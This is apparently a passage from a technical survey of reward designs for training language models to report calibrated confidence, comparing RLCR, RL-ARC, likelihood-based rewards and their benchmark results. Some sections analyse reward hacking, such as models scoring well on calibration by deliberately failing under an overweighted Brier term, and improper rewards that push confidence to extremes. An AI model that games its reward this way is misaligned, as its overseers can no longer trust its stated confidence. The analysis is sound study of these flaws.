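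This suggests that the analysis mostly spells out doubts that a capable reader could find in the solution itself. The evidence is indirect, since the solutions came from two different models and may have differed in other ways. It also shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it to choose its confidence.

On mathematics, the analyses were often generic. One problem asked how many different films five friends had watched. The RLCR model answered 71 instead of 63 because it did not subtract some of the films that smaller groups had watched together. Its analysis did not identify this mistake and instead described doubts about the wording of the problem. The model stated a confidence of 0.6.

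Training answers and confidence together may also help. Damani and colleagues took the accuracy-trained model and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence, leaving its answers fixed much as *Rewarding Doubt* does. The resulting model had 62.0% accuracy on HotpotQA and an ECE of 0.08, but its AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that accuracy-only training may leave a model's responses too uniform for it to be a good starting point for further training.

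### Models that use only a few confidence values

RLCR also improved calibration in two other models trained on HotpotQA, though less in the newer one, Qwen3-8B. With OLMo-2-7B, accuracy was 61.7% under the accuracy reward and 61.3% under RLCR, and ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 62.7% under the accuracy reward and 61.8% under RLCR, but ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. AUROC was 0.58 for both RLCR models, not far above chance.

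Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for the weaker result. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics and found that ECE fell while AUROC did not rise. Before training, the model tended to give one of a few high confidence scores. It still used only a few scores after training, but it had shifted between them so that its average confidence was closer to its average accuracy. It had not learned which answers were doubtful. It was right 39.1% less often on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

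Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model writes. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from any confidence value is proportional to how often the model already uses it. If the model writes 0.3 in 1% of its responses, that value appears in only about 28% of groups of 32 responses, so the model may rarely produce it even where it would be the best value to report.

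Their remedy is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between its own correctness (1 or 0) and the success rate on that question. If 40% of the responses are right, the target is 0.7 for the right ones and 0.2 for the wrong ones, which averages out to 0.4. Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, they drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from all these examples but learns reasoning only from the correct ones. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement-learning methods, the supervised training improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers, with comparable accuracy.

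Damani and colleagues tried a different warm-up for their mathematics model, showing it 500 detailed analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, without confidence values. After RLCR training, this model had the best calibration of all their mathematics models, with an AUROC of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.08. But its accuracy on new subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up.

The accuracy loss was partly superficial. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer space. After the researchers added an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers there for non-mathematical questions, accuracy rose to 49.8%, recovering 6.0 of the 7.1 lost points. ECE worsened from 0.18 to 0.21 but was still better than plain RLCR's 0.25.

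### RL-ARC and the cost in accuracy

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for two confidences, one in its reasoning, $c_r$, and one in its answer, $c_a$. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract

$$\begin{cases} 0.4\,(c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0.15\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer receives the highest reward when both confidences are high, and a wrong answer receives a larger penalty when the model's confidence in its reasoning is high. The reward function checks only the final answer, not the reasoning.

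Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematics problem sets and six from other subjects. The Llama model had previously learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Each table cell gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model and test subject | Accuracy reward | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | 56.5%, 0.18 |
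| Qwen2.5-7B, other | 47.6%, 0.50 | 46.0%, 0.20 | 47.3%, 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, other | 47.2%, 0.48 | 51.0%, 0.22 | 51.6%, 0.17 |
| Llama 8B, maths | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |
| Llama 8B, other | 40.5%, 0.53 | 42.1%, 0.28 | 43.3%, 0.19 |

RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR in every row and was more accurate. Some of these differences may be noise. The mathematics average weights each test set equally, and two of the sets have only 30 problems, so a single problem in either one changes the average by 0.56 points. When the researchers varied the weights of the two penalties on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy ranged from 54.1% to 57.6% with no clear pattern. RLCR had the lower ECE on Big-Math, the test set closest to the training problems, at 0.03 compared with 0.06 for RL-ARC.

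The extra penalties also make the reward slightly improper. To maximise its expected reward, a model with a 50% chance of being right should state about 47%, and one with a 70% chance about 67%. This bias is too small to explain the improvement. When only wrong answers are penalised, the model could avoid the penalty by always writing $c_r = 0$, which would leave the RLCR reward and its honest optimum unchanged. Yet this version had the lowest ECE on other subjects, at 0.15. The benefit probably comes from the penalty's effect during training, since a model that learns to write a lower confidence value in its reasoning may also write a lower one in its answer.

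A control experiment suggests that much of the gain comes from lowering confidence in general. Lee and Lee shuffled the Qwen2.5-7B model's confidences among its answers, and ECE rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 on mathematics and from 0.16 to 0.19 on other subjects. AUROC on other subjects was 0.54 for both RLCR and RL-ARC, so under either method this model's confidences were little help in deciding which answers to check.

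Their reruns also show a larger loss for RLCR than the original experiments did. RLCR scored 0.6 to 7.4 points lower than the accuracy reward on mathematics, and 1.6 points lower on HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-7B. Most comparisons on familiar subjects show a small loss, which fits the composite reward's weaker incentive to improve on hard questions.

These losses are small compared with those from a badly weighted reward. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. On one group of test questions, accuracy was 63.2% with equal weights and 53.0% when the Brier score had double weight. On a harder group, doubling the weight reduced accuracy from 41.8% to 23.2%. But the double-weight model had the better ECE, Brier score and AUROC on both groups, because a model that has learned to give wrong answers can easily assign them the right confidence. Good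 calibration figures are therefore reassuring only if accuracy has not fallen.

The unmodified log score carries the same risk, but Damani and colleagues saw no deliberate failure when they replaced the Brier score with it on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07.

### Token probabilities in decision tasks

Some applications need only a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and can use its token probability as the confidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training Qwen3 models for such tasks, using 500 examples each. Supervised training maximised the log-likelihood of the correct label, with no reasoning before it. GRPO used an accuracy reward and let the model reason first. Each cell gives accuracy and ECE.

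| Training | CommonsenseQA, 1.7B | CommonsenseQA, 4B | CommonsenseQA, 8B | Content moderation, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5%, 0.299 | 77.0%, 0.210 | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.8%, 0.173 |
| Supervised | 68.6%, 0.074 | 79.1%, 0.088 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 88.1%, 0.039 |
| GRPO, accuracy reward | 73.7%, 0.244 | 81.8%, 0.170 | 83.8%, 0.148 | 88.8%, 0.107 |
| GRPO with calibration loss | 73.7%, 0.160 | 79.2%, 0.129 | 82.4%, 0.106 | 88.5%, 0.071 |

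Supervised training gave much better calibration than GRPO but lower accuracy. Only the GRPO models reasoned before answering, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

The reasoning appears to make the label's probability uninformative. The researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models and found that at least 94% of the labels had a probability above 0.99. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different label. The model switched to that label in 92% to 100% of cases, again with near-certainty. When the model writes the label, it is only copying the conclusion of the preceding text. GRPO therefore has almost no responses with lower label probabilities to reinforce, much as RLCR has few low stated confidences to reinforce in Qwen3-8B.

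Yaldiz and colleagues therefore removed the label from the GRPO update and trained its probability directly. The target is full probability on that label if the answer is correct, and equal probability for every option if it is wrong. The last row of the table shows the results. This method preserved accuracy in most cases, but reduced it by 2.7 points on CommonsenseQA at 4 billion parameters.

The targets themselves cause some overconfidence. With $K$ options and a probability $p$ of being right, the average target for the chosen label is $p + (1-p)/K$, which exceeds $p$ unless $p = 1$. In content moderation, with two labels and 88.5% accuracy, the confidence of a model that matched its targets perfectly would exceed its accuracy by about 6 percentage points. The measured ECE was 0.071.

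Correcting a model's probabilities after training can achieve much of the same benefit. Yaldiz and colleagues tried isotonic regression, which uses labelled examples to fit a rising curve from a model's probabilities to its observed accuracy. On content moderation, it reduced the 8B model's ECE from 0.107 to 0.041 after ordinary GRPO, and from 0.071 to 0.038 after their own method. They chose each model's best checkpoint by its performance on the test set, so the results for all the trained models may somewhat overstate their performance.

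### Several answers in one response

A doctor with an unclear case needs a list of possible diagnoses, with a probability for each. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to this task. The model, Qwen3-8B, reasons once and then writes three different answers, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average of the three Brier losses. Each answer's Brier loss therefore has a third of the weight of its accuracy reward, which is well within the safe range.

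The researchers tested the method on medical diagnosis (DDXPlus), question answering with missing paragraphs (HotpotQA), and short programming tasks (MBPP). The table gives accuracy and ECE for the first answer in each response.

| Test | RLCR, one answer | RLCR, three answers | Accuracy reward, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 55%, 0.02 | 43%, 0.01 | 42%, 0.16 |
| HotpotQA | 17%, 0.13 | 19%, 0.31 | 19%, 0.38 |
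| Programming | 27%, 0.53 | 48%, 0.37 | 49%, 0.54 |

The calibration term barely reduced accuracy (last two columns). Asking for three answers made the first diagnosis 12 points less accurate, but the lists contained more correct diagnoses than three separate responses from the one-answer model, and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378.

On HotpotQA, the model's first answer was less well calibrated than with ordinary RLCR. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer. The training program rejected totals above 100% but allowed lower ones, and calibrated totals would usually have been far lower. Puri and colleagues attribute the error to a habit the model had before reinforcement learning and did not explore enough to overcome.

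## Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

When a training question has a known answer, a program can reward the reference-answer likelihood instead of asking the model how confident it is. The reward is usually the log-probability $\ln \pi(a^\star \mid p, z)$ of the reference answer $a^\star$ given the prompt $p$ and the model's reasoning $z$, which the model writes without seeing $a^\star$. Since the program does not need to mark the model's own answer, the method also works for proofs, essays and other answers that no simple rule can check.

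### Supported and lucky answers

Suppose a model is asked twice for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" both times. In the first response, it recalls that the country built a new capital as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, then gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9. In the second, it reasons that the capital is probably one of the largest cities, which leaves "Canberra" with a probability of 0.05, but the model happens to sample it. An accuracy reward gives both responses 1. The log-probability reward gives them −0.105 and −2.996, so training reinforces the first response's reasoning and discourages the second's, which led to the correct answer only by luck.

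This reward can distinguish between two individual correct answers, unlike a log score on stated confidence, because the model reports no separate confidence that it could misstate. The model also gains nothing by failing on purpose, since reasoning towards a wrong answer lowers the probability of the right one.

The reward measures how likely the reasoning makes the reference answer, not whether the reasoning is valid. A model that argued for Canberra because "capital" also begins with C might reach 0.9 too, and would then earn the same reward. A calculation with two errors that cancel out would also be rewarded. When the model copies the conclusion of its reasoning with near-certainty, as in the tests by Yaldiz and colleagues, the reward indicates little more than whether that conclusion matches the answer key.

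Valid reasoning can also receive too little reward. If the reference answer is 8/5 and the reasoning leads to 1.6, the model may give "8/5" a very low probability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic marking, notes that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

### Plain probability and its logarithm

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, leave out the logarithm and reward the probability itself, a method they call VeriFree. If only one string counts as correct, this equals the accuracy reward on average:

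$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid p,z)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}(a = a^\star)\bigr] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid p,z)\,\mathbf{1}(a = a^\star) = \pi(a^\star \mid p,z).$$

If a piece of reasoning gives the right answer a probability of 0.05, an accuracy reward would be 1 in about one response out of 20 and 0 in the rest. VeriFree gives that reasoning a reward of 0.05 every time. This removes the randomness of sampling the final answer, and the researchers prove that it never makes the estimated update noisier. They compared VeriFree with training on rewards from a separate marking model. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the marking model. At 1.7 billion parameters, the scores were 46.9% and 47.0%.

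The logarithm changes what a model should do when it is unsure. Suppose its reasoning narrows a question to two answers, and in such cases the first answer is right 60% of the time. If the model gives the first answer probability $x$ and the other $1-x$, the expected plain-probability reward is

$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x,$$

which is highest at $x = 1$. This is the linear score that Gneiting and Raftery warn against. The expected log reward, $0.6\ln x + 0.4\ln(1-x)$, is highest at $x = 0.6$, because the log score is strictly proper. Plain probability and accuracy therefore teach a model to commit to the likeliest answer, while log-probability teaches it to divide its probability according to the odds.

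The logarithm also gives more weight to improvements on very unlikely answers. Raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 0.009 to the plain reward but 2.303 to the log reward. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about the same to both, 0.090 and 0.095.

### The two parts of the update

An accuracy reward is a fixed number once the program has marked the answer. The log-probability reward depends on the model's parameters $\theta$, so an update can raise it both by changing the reasoning and by changing the answer's probability after that reasoning. The expected reward for one prompt is

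$$J(\theta) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid p)\,\ln \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid p,z).$$

Applying the product rule, and replacing $\nabla\pi$ with $\pi\,\nabla\ln\pi$, gives the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the reward fastest:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\underbrace{\ln \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid p,z)\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(z \mid p)}_{\text{reasoning term}} + \underbrace{\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid p,z)}_{\text{answer term}}\Bigr].$$

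The reasoning term is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the log-probability as the reward for $z$. The answer term is ordinary supervised learning. It makes the reference answer more probable after whatever reasoning the model wrote. If the model writes no reasoning, only the answer term remains.

When the reward is the plain probability, the same steps give an answer term of $\pi_\theta(a^\star \mid p,z)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(a^\star \mid p,z)$, so the supervised part is weighted by that probability. This table shows the weights for the two Canberra responses. Each response's baseline is the other's reward, a method called leave-one-out (RLOO).

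| Reward | Reasoning term, 0.9 response | Reasoning term, 0.05 response | Answer term, 0.9 response | Answer term, 0.05 response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | +2.89 | −2.89 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain probability | +0.85 | −0.85 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Zhou and colleagues consider the constant weight on the answer term a flaw. If a model's reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the correct answer is 6, the log reward still trains it to write 6 afterwards, which could teach it to ignore its own conclusions.

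Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, varied this weight and found that the best value depends on answer length. For short answers to mathematics problems, weights between 0 and 0.01 worked best. They suspect that a larger weight leads the model to memorise answers regardless of its reasoning. For long proofs, a weight of about 1 worked best, and removing the answer term made the final result worse. They suggest that the reasoning before a proof is usually only an outline, so the model still has to learn to write the proof itself.

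### Averaging over tokens or over responses

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unlikely token can dominate it. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a three-token answer with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five, although the model has barely changed. *RLPR* instead rewards the average token probability, which rises only from 0.537 to 0.550. It also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so a model gets no reward for an answer it would have given anyway.

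To test the reward, human annotators marked sampled responses to 50 general questions and 50 mathematics problems. On the general questions, the average token probability ranked correct responses above wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.90. A trained marking model scored 0.69, and fixed rules scored 0.61 because they often rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording. On mathematics, the rules already scored 0.95.

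In training on general questions, replacing the average with the product reduced accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%. VeriFree avoids this problem by using only questions whose answers have fewer than seven tokens. In its creators' tests, VeriFree did at least as well as a marking model at the larger model sizes. But when Yu and colleagues retrained it on their own base model, it averaged 49.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for rule-based accuracy rewards and 53.6% for their own method, RLPR. *Checking the Checkers* warns that papers in this field use different graders, so their scores for the same method can differ.

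JEPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, averages over responses instead of tokens. For a group of $G$ responses, it rewards

$$\ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\pi(a^\star \mid p, z_i)\Bigr).$$

For the two Canberra responses this is $\ln 0.475 = -0.744$, while the average of the two log rewards is −1.551. One bad line of reasoning therefore lowers the reward less if the others support the answer. The average of the logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the model's overall chance of producing the answer, and the group version comes closer to that value as $G$ grows.

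### Comparing the rewards

Kwiatkowski and colleagues published the most systematic comparison of these rewards in February 2026. They trained two small models, the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on four datasets. MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000, have short answers that a program can check. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and NuminaProof, a set of mathematical proofs, have long answers and about 50,000 examples each.

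They compared the accuracy reward with plain probability, average token probability, log-probability, log-probability per token and JEPO. They also trained the models to write the answers directly, without reasoning, for comparison. All the reinforcement-learning runs used leave-one-out baselines, except JEPO, which has its own group version. The main runs on short answers sampled 32 responses per question. This table gives the results for Qwen on MATH, averaged over two runs.

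| Training reward | Greedy success | Sampled success | Perplexity | Reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 | 222 |
| Accuracy | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 | 452 |
| Plain probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 | 429 |
| Average token probability | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 | 420 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 | 381 |
| Log-probability per token | 56.1% | 42.5% | 1.64 | 372 |
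| Supervised, no reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 | 5 |

Greedy success is accuracy when the software always takes the most likely token. Sampled success is accuracy when it draws tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Perplexity measures how improbable the reference answers are under the model. It is $e$ raised to minus the average log-probability per token, so the best possible value is 1. A perplexity of 1.55 means the model gives the tokens of the reference answers a geometric mean probability of about 0.65, while 8.25 corresponds to about 0.12.

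Log-probability and accuracy rewards therefore produced models with nearly the same greedy success but very different probabilities. To see how this can happen, suppose two models answer 100 questions with one-token answers. The hedging model ranks the correct answer first on 57 questions, giving it a probability of 0.7, and gives it 0.1 on the other 43. The committed model ranks the correct answer first on 56 questions, giving it a probability of 0.98, and gives it 0.005 on the other 44.

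| Model | Greedy success | Sampled success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 57% | 44.2% | 3.3 |
| Committed | 56% | 55.1% | 10.4 |

Greedy decoding uses only the order of the answers, so hedging doesn't reduce accuracy. Sampling sometimes draws one of the alternatives, so the hedging model misses 30% of the questions it would otherwise get right. Perplexity depends mostly on the questions where the model is wrong, because the logarithm of 0.005 is far lower than that of 0.1. A user who always takes the most likely answer can have the better probabilities without losing accuracy, but one who samples at full randomness loses 11 percentage points on MATH.

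Some of the committed models' high perplexity comes from responses that disagree. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged the reference answer's probability over 32 lines of reasoning, perplexity fell from 5.85 to about 2.8 for the plain-probability model, but only from 1.55 to about 1.5 for the log-probability model. The plain-probability model often commits to different answers in different responses.

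A model can have low perplexity and still be inaccurate. The model trained without reasoning has a perplexity of 1.99 but solves 18% of the problems. High perplexity is not always a sign of overconfidence, because a model may assign more probability to another form of the same answer. Tang and colleagues found that accuracy rose under a reward that accepted equivalent forms, although the probability of the reference answers did not improve.

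The pattern for sampling and perplexity held for both models on both sets of short answers, but the small advantage in greedy success did not.

| Model and data | Greedy success: accuracy reward | Greedy success: log-probability | Sampled success: accuracy reward | Sampled success: log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7% | 43.3% | 41.4% | 34.7% |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9% | 56.8% | 55.4% | 44.2% |
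| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6% | 32.4% | 28.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3% | 37.9% | 38.6% | 25.8% |

With groups of 4 responses instead of 32, the order on MATH reversed for Qwen, with 53.2% for the accuracy reward and 51.7% for log-probability. The two rewards therefore seem about equal in greedy success. The researchers ran JEPO only with groups of 4, and its greedy success in the same setting was 54.0%. Its sampled success (42.6%) was between those of log-probability (36.4%) and plain probability (48.8%), as its formula would suggest. The researchers concluded that JEPO's small differences from log-probability did not justify its extra complexity.

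### The loss of written reasoning

Plain probability fails as a reward for long answers because it is too small. If each token of a 300-token proof has an average probability of 1/2.77, the whole proof has a probability of about $10^{-133}$. Every response gets a reward of practically zero, and the model learns nothing. On NuminaProof, Qwen's perplexity was 3.27 both before and after training with plain probability.

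Log-probability reduced the perplexity to 2.77, but the model stopped reasoning. Its written reasoning shrank from 226 tokens to 5, including formatting, and Llama's shrank from 474 to 9. The other log-based rewards and average token probability also shortened the reasoning on the proofs, to between 9 and 34 tokens. Without reasoning, only the answer term of the gradient still trains the model, and the perplexities came within about 0.02 of those from supervised training without reasoning. On short answers, the reasoning also shrank at first under log-probability but then recovered.

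Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial drop to the untrained models. They sampled 1,000 responses to each of 100 questions and found that, among responses to the same question, longer reasoning went with a lower log-probability for the reference answer. On the proofs, this relationship disappeared when they pooled all the questions. But the baseline compares responses to the same question, so training still favoured short reasoning.

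They tried three remedies:

- A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept the reasoning longer but made the reference answers less probable.
- A penalty for each token below a minimum length, set between 100 and 500 tokens, had the same drawback. The researchers set its size to cancel out roughly what the model had gained by shortening its reasoning.
- A warm start trained the model to write reference answers after reasoning that it had generated earlier, without training the reasoning itself. Reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only matched that of supervised training.

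The researchers offer two explanations for why reasoning did not help, and neither is complete. The first is that long reasoning may take longer to learn, because a single reward gives little information about which of several hundred tokens mattered. This would fit the drop and recovery on short answers, but it doesn't explain why plain probability caused no such drop there, and if it were right, the length penalties should have helped. The second is that a long answer may give the model enough tokens to work through the problem internally as it writes, so it may not need to reason beforehand. The researchers suggest testing this with answers of intermediate length.

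Tang and colleagues had a more encouraging result on a similar set of proofs: JEPO gave test answers a higher probability than supervised training did, with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that these runs were about ten times longer, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, so reasoning may help only with much more computation. Both groups judged the proofs by likelihood alone, which favours text resembling one particular proof and can penalise a valid proof that uses a different approach.

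Reasoning can also collapse even when training uses no likelihood reward. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a model that, after about 70 steps of GRPO, sharply shortened its reasoning and began to guess. Rewarding length without a limit produced repetitive nonsense, and rewarding a target length produced coherent filler followed by a guess. The paper proposes rewarding length only when the final answer is correct. For long proofs, this would require the correctness check that likelihood rewards are meant to replace.

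### GeneralThinker

All these rewards give one score to a whole line of reasoning. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) keeps the log-probability reward but divides the credit among the tokens. The method doesn't check whether the model's own answer is correct.

For each reasoning token, the program computes its log-probability when the prompt also contains the reference answer, and subtracts its log-probability under a frozen copy of the original model that sees only the question. A high value suggests that the token fits the answer. The program standardises these values within each response, limits them to the range from −2 to 2, and rescales them to weights $\omega_t$ between −1 and 1. If $A$ is the advantage of the response under the log-probability reward, token $t$ receives

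$$A_t = A + \lambda\,|A|\,\omega_t, \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

In a response with an advantage of 1, each token's advantage is therefore between 0.9 and 1.1. The correction can never turn a positive advantage negative. Piao and Park also treat the reward as a fixed number during the update, which removes the answer term from the gradient.

They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 21,204 questions from mathematics and other subjects. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics and science benchmarks and four general ones. "Unrestricted" means that the correction is not limited to ±2 and can change the sign of the advantage.

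| Training | Mathematics and science | General |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 31.2% |
| Accuracy reward | 31.5% | 34.6% |
| Log-probability reward | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| With unrestricted token correction | 31.9% | 34.3% |
| With limit only | 33.0% | 34.5% |
| With sign protection only | 32.3% | 35.1% |
| GeneralThinker (both) | 34.0% | 37.0% |

The plain log-probability reward did as well as the accuracy reward on mathematics and science, and better on general questions. The evidence for the token correction is weaker. More than half of its 2.5-point gain on mathematics and science comes from AMC23, a set of competition problems on which accuracy rose from 20% to 30%. AMC23 scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems, so the gain there is four more correct answers.

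The result also depends heavily on $\lambda$. At 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, average accuracy on general questions was between 34.0% and 35.0%, below the 36.4% of the log-probability reward without correction. The researchers compared these values on the same benchmarks as their main results, which favours the chosen setting. They also acknowledge that the token scores may reward superficial cues, including words that reveal the answer, instead of steps that caused the model to reach the answer.

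### Adding an accuracy reward

A developer can also add the accuracy reward to the log-probability of the reference answer. Unlike the composite rewards on stated confidence, this one never gives a higher reward for failing on purpose, whatever the weight, because both terms increase as the right answer becomes more probable. But the accuracy weight affects calibration here, which it doesn't do with stated confidence, because the same probabilities determine both how often the model samples the right answer and how it scores on likelihood. In the example with two possible answers at 60% and 40%, the log-probability reward alone is highest when the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.6. Adding an accuracy reward of equal weight moves the best value to 0.65, and giving accuracy ten times the weight moves it to 0.85.

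Yu and colleagues tested a combination of this kind on mathematics problems, adding the advantages from a rule-based accuracy reward to those from average token probability. Accuracy on TheoremQA rose from 44.8% to 48.8%, but on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, it fell from 50.0% to 49.0%. They argue that the likelihood adds useful detail, since 199 is a better answer than 1 when the reference answer is 200. This holds for estimates, but in many mathematics problems a numerically closer answer does not come from a more correct argument.

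Tang and colleagues switched between the rewards instead of adding them. Their training set had about 22,000 mathematics problems, and the automatic checker could not mark at least 40% of the answers. If the checker accepted any of the sampled responses to a problem, the program used the accuracy reward, and otherwise it used JEPO. On a 70-billion-parameter model, this combination did about as well as the accuracy reward alone on the checker's score, and slightly better when a language model also judged the answers the checker had rejected. The model trained this way gave the reference answers a probability between those given by models trained with either method alone.

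Likelihood can also help decide which parts of a correct solution to keep. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much each reasoning step raises the log-probability of the reference answer per token. It uses these gains to distribute a length penalty among the steps, and trains on this penalty together with the correctness of the final answer.

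## Rewards that favour certainty itself

Rewarding the log-probability of a reference answer encourages honest probabilities because the answer key determines which answer is scored. Some rewards instead use the log-probability of an answer the model sampled. The model can then raise its average reward by concentrating its probability on whichever answers score well, so the formula rewards certainty. Small changes to rewards based on stated confidence have a similar effect.

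### Three averages of a logarithm

Suppose a question has options A, B and C. Among the questions that the model cannot tell apart from this one, A is right 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Call these true probabilities $q$ and the model's own probabilities $\pi$. Three rewards look much alike:

- $\sum q \ln \pi$ is the log of the model's probability for the correct option, averaged over true outcomes.
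- $\sum \pi \ln \pi$ is the log of the model's probability for an option that it sampled, averaged over its own samples.
- $\sum \pi \ln q$ is the log of a target probability for the sampled option, again averaged over the model's samples. The target might come from annotators' votes or another model. Here it equals the truth.

The first is the log score, which is highest when $\pi = q$. The second is minus the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It reaches its maximum of zero when any one option has all the probability. The third is linear in $\pi$, so it is highest when all the probability is on the option with the largest target, here A.

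| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | $\sum q \ln \pi$ | $\sum \pi \ln \pi$ | $\sum \pi \ln q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% (honest) | −0.898 | −0.898 | −0.898 |
| One third each | −1.099 | −1.099 | −1.339 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | −1.854 | −0.112 | −0.536 |
| 1%, 1%, 98% | −4.147 | −0.112 | −2.274 |

An honest model scores the same under all three rewards, so they differ only once training changes its probabilities. Moving from honest probabilities to 98% on A lowers the first reward by 0.956 but raises the second by 0.786 and the third by 0.362. The second rises just as much if the model puts 98% on C, which is wrong nine times out of ten. The third at least favours the most likely answer, as an accuracy reward does, provided the target is good.

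### Bonuses for confident correct answers

A developer might reward stated confidence $c$ by adding $\alpha c$ to the reward for a correct answer and subtracting $\beta c$ from the reward for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected effect is

$$p\,\alpha c - (1-p)\,\beta c = c\,\bigl[(\alpha+\beta)p - \beta\bigr].$$

This is a straight line in $c$. It slopes upwards when $p$ is above $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ and downwards when $p$ is below it, so the best report is always 1 or 0.

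Penalising the absolute gap between confidence and correctness, $|c-y|$, is equivalent to using the linear score that Gneiting and Raftery warn against. The best report is again 1 when the probability of being correct is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below. Squaring the gap would give the Brier score, which is proper.

A third faulty form adds a log term to correct answers only, so that a correct answer earns $1+\ln c$ and a wrong one earns 0. The expected reward, $p(1+\ln c)$, rises with $c$ whenever $p$ is above zero, so full confidence is best even for an answer with a 1% chance of being right. The formula lacks the $\ln(1-c)$ that the log score gives to wrong answers. The reference-answer reward doesn't need this term because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so any probability on a wrong answer already lowers the score.

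| Reward on stated confidence | Best report if right 30% of the time | 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log or Brier score | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| $+c$ if right, $-c$ if wrong; or absolute gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $+0.1c$ if right, $-0.3c$ if wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Log bonus on correct answers only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The linear bonus can still be useful to someone who needs to know only whether a model's chance of being right exceeds the switch point, $t$. Its expected value is $(\alpha+\beta)\,c\,(p-t)$, which is a threshold reward where reporting 1 replaces answering and reporting 0 replaces abstaining. If a model had fully optimised this bonus, a 1 would mean only that its chance of being right exceeds $t$, so it would be a mistake to read the 1 as certainty.

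### Two published examples

*From Meta-Thought to Execution* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses a linear bonus to train models on mathematics. It calculates confidence from the model's token predictions instead of asking the model to state it. For each number in a solution that did not appear in the problem, it measures the entropy of the model's prediction at that point. The confidence is $c = e^{-H_{\max}}$, where $H_{\max}$ is the highest of these entropies. If the least certain of these predictions is an even choice between two tokens, $c$ is 0.5.

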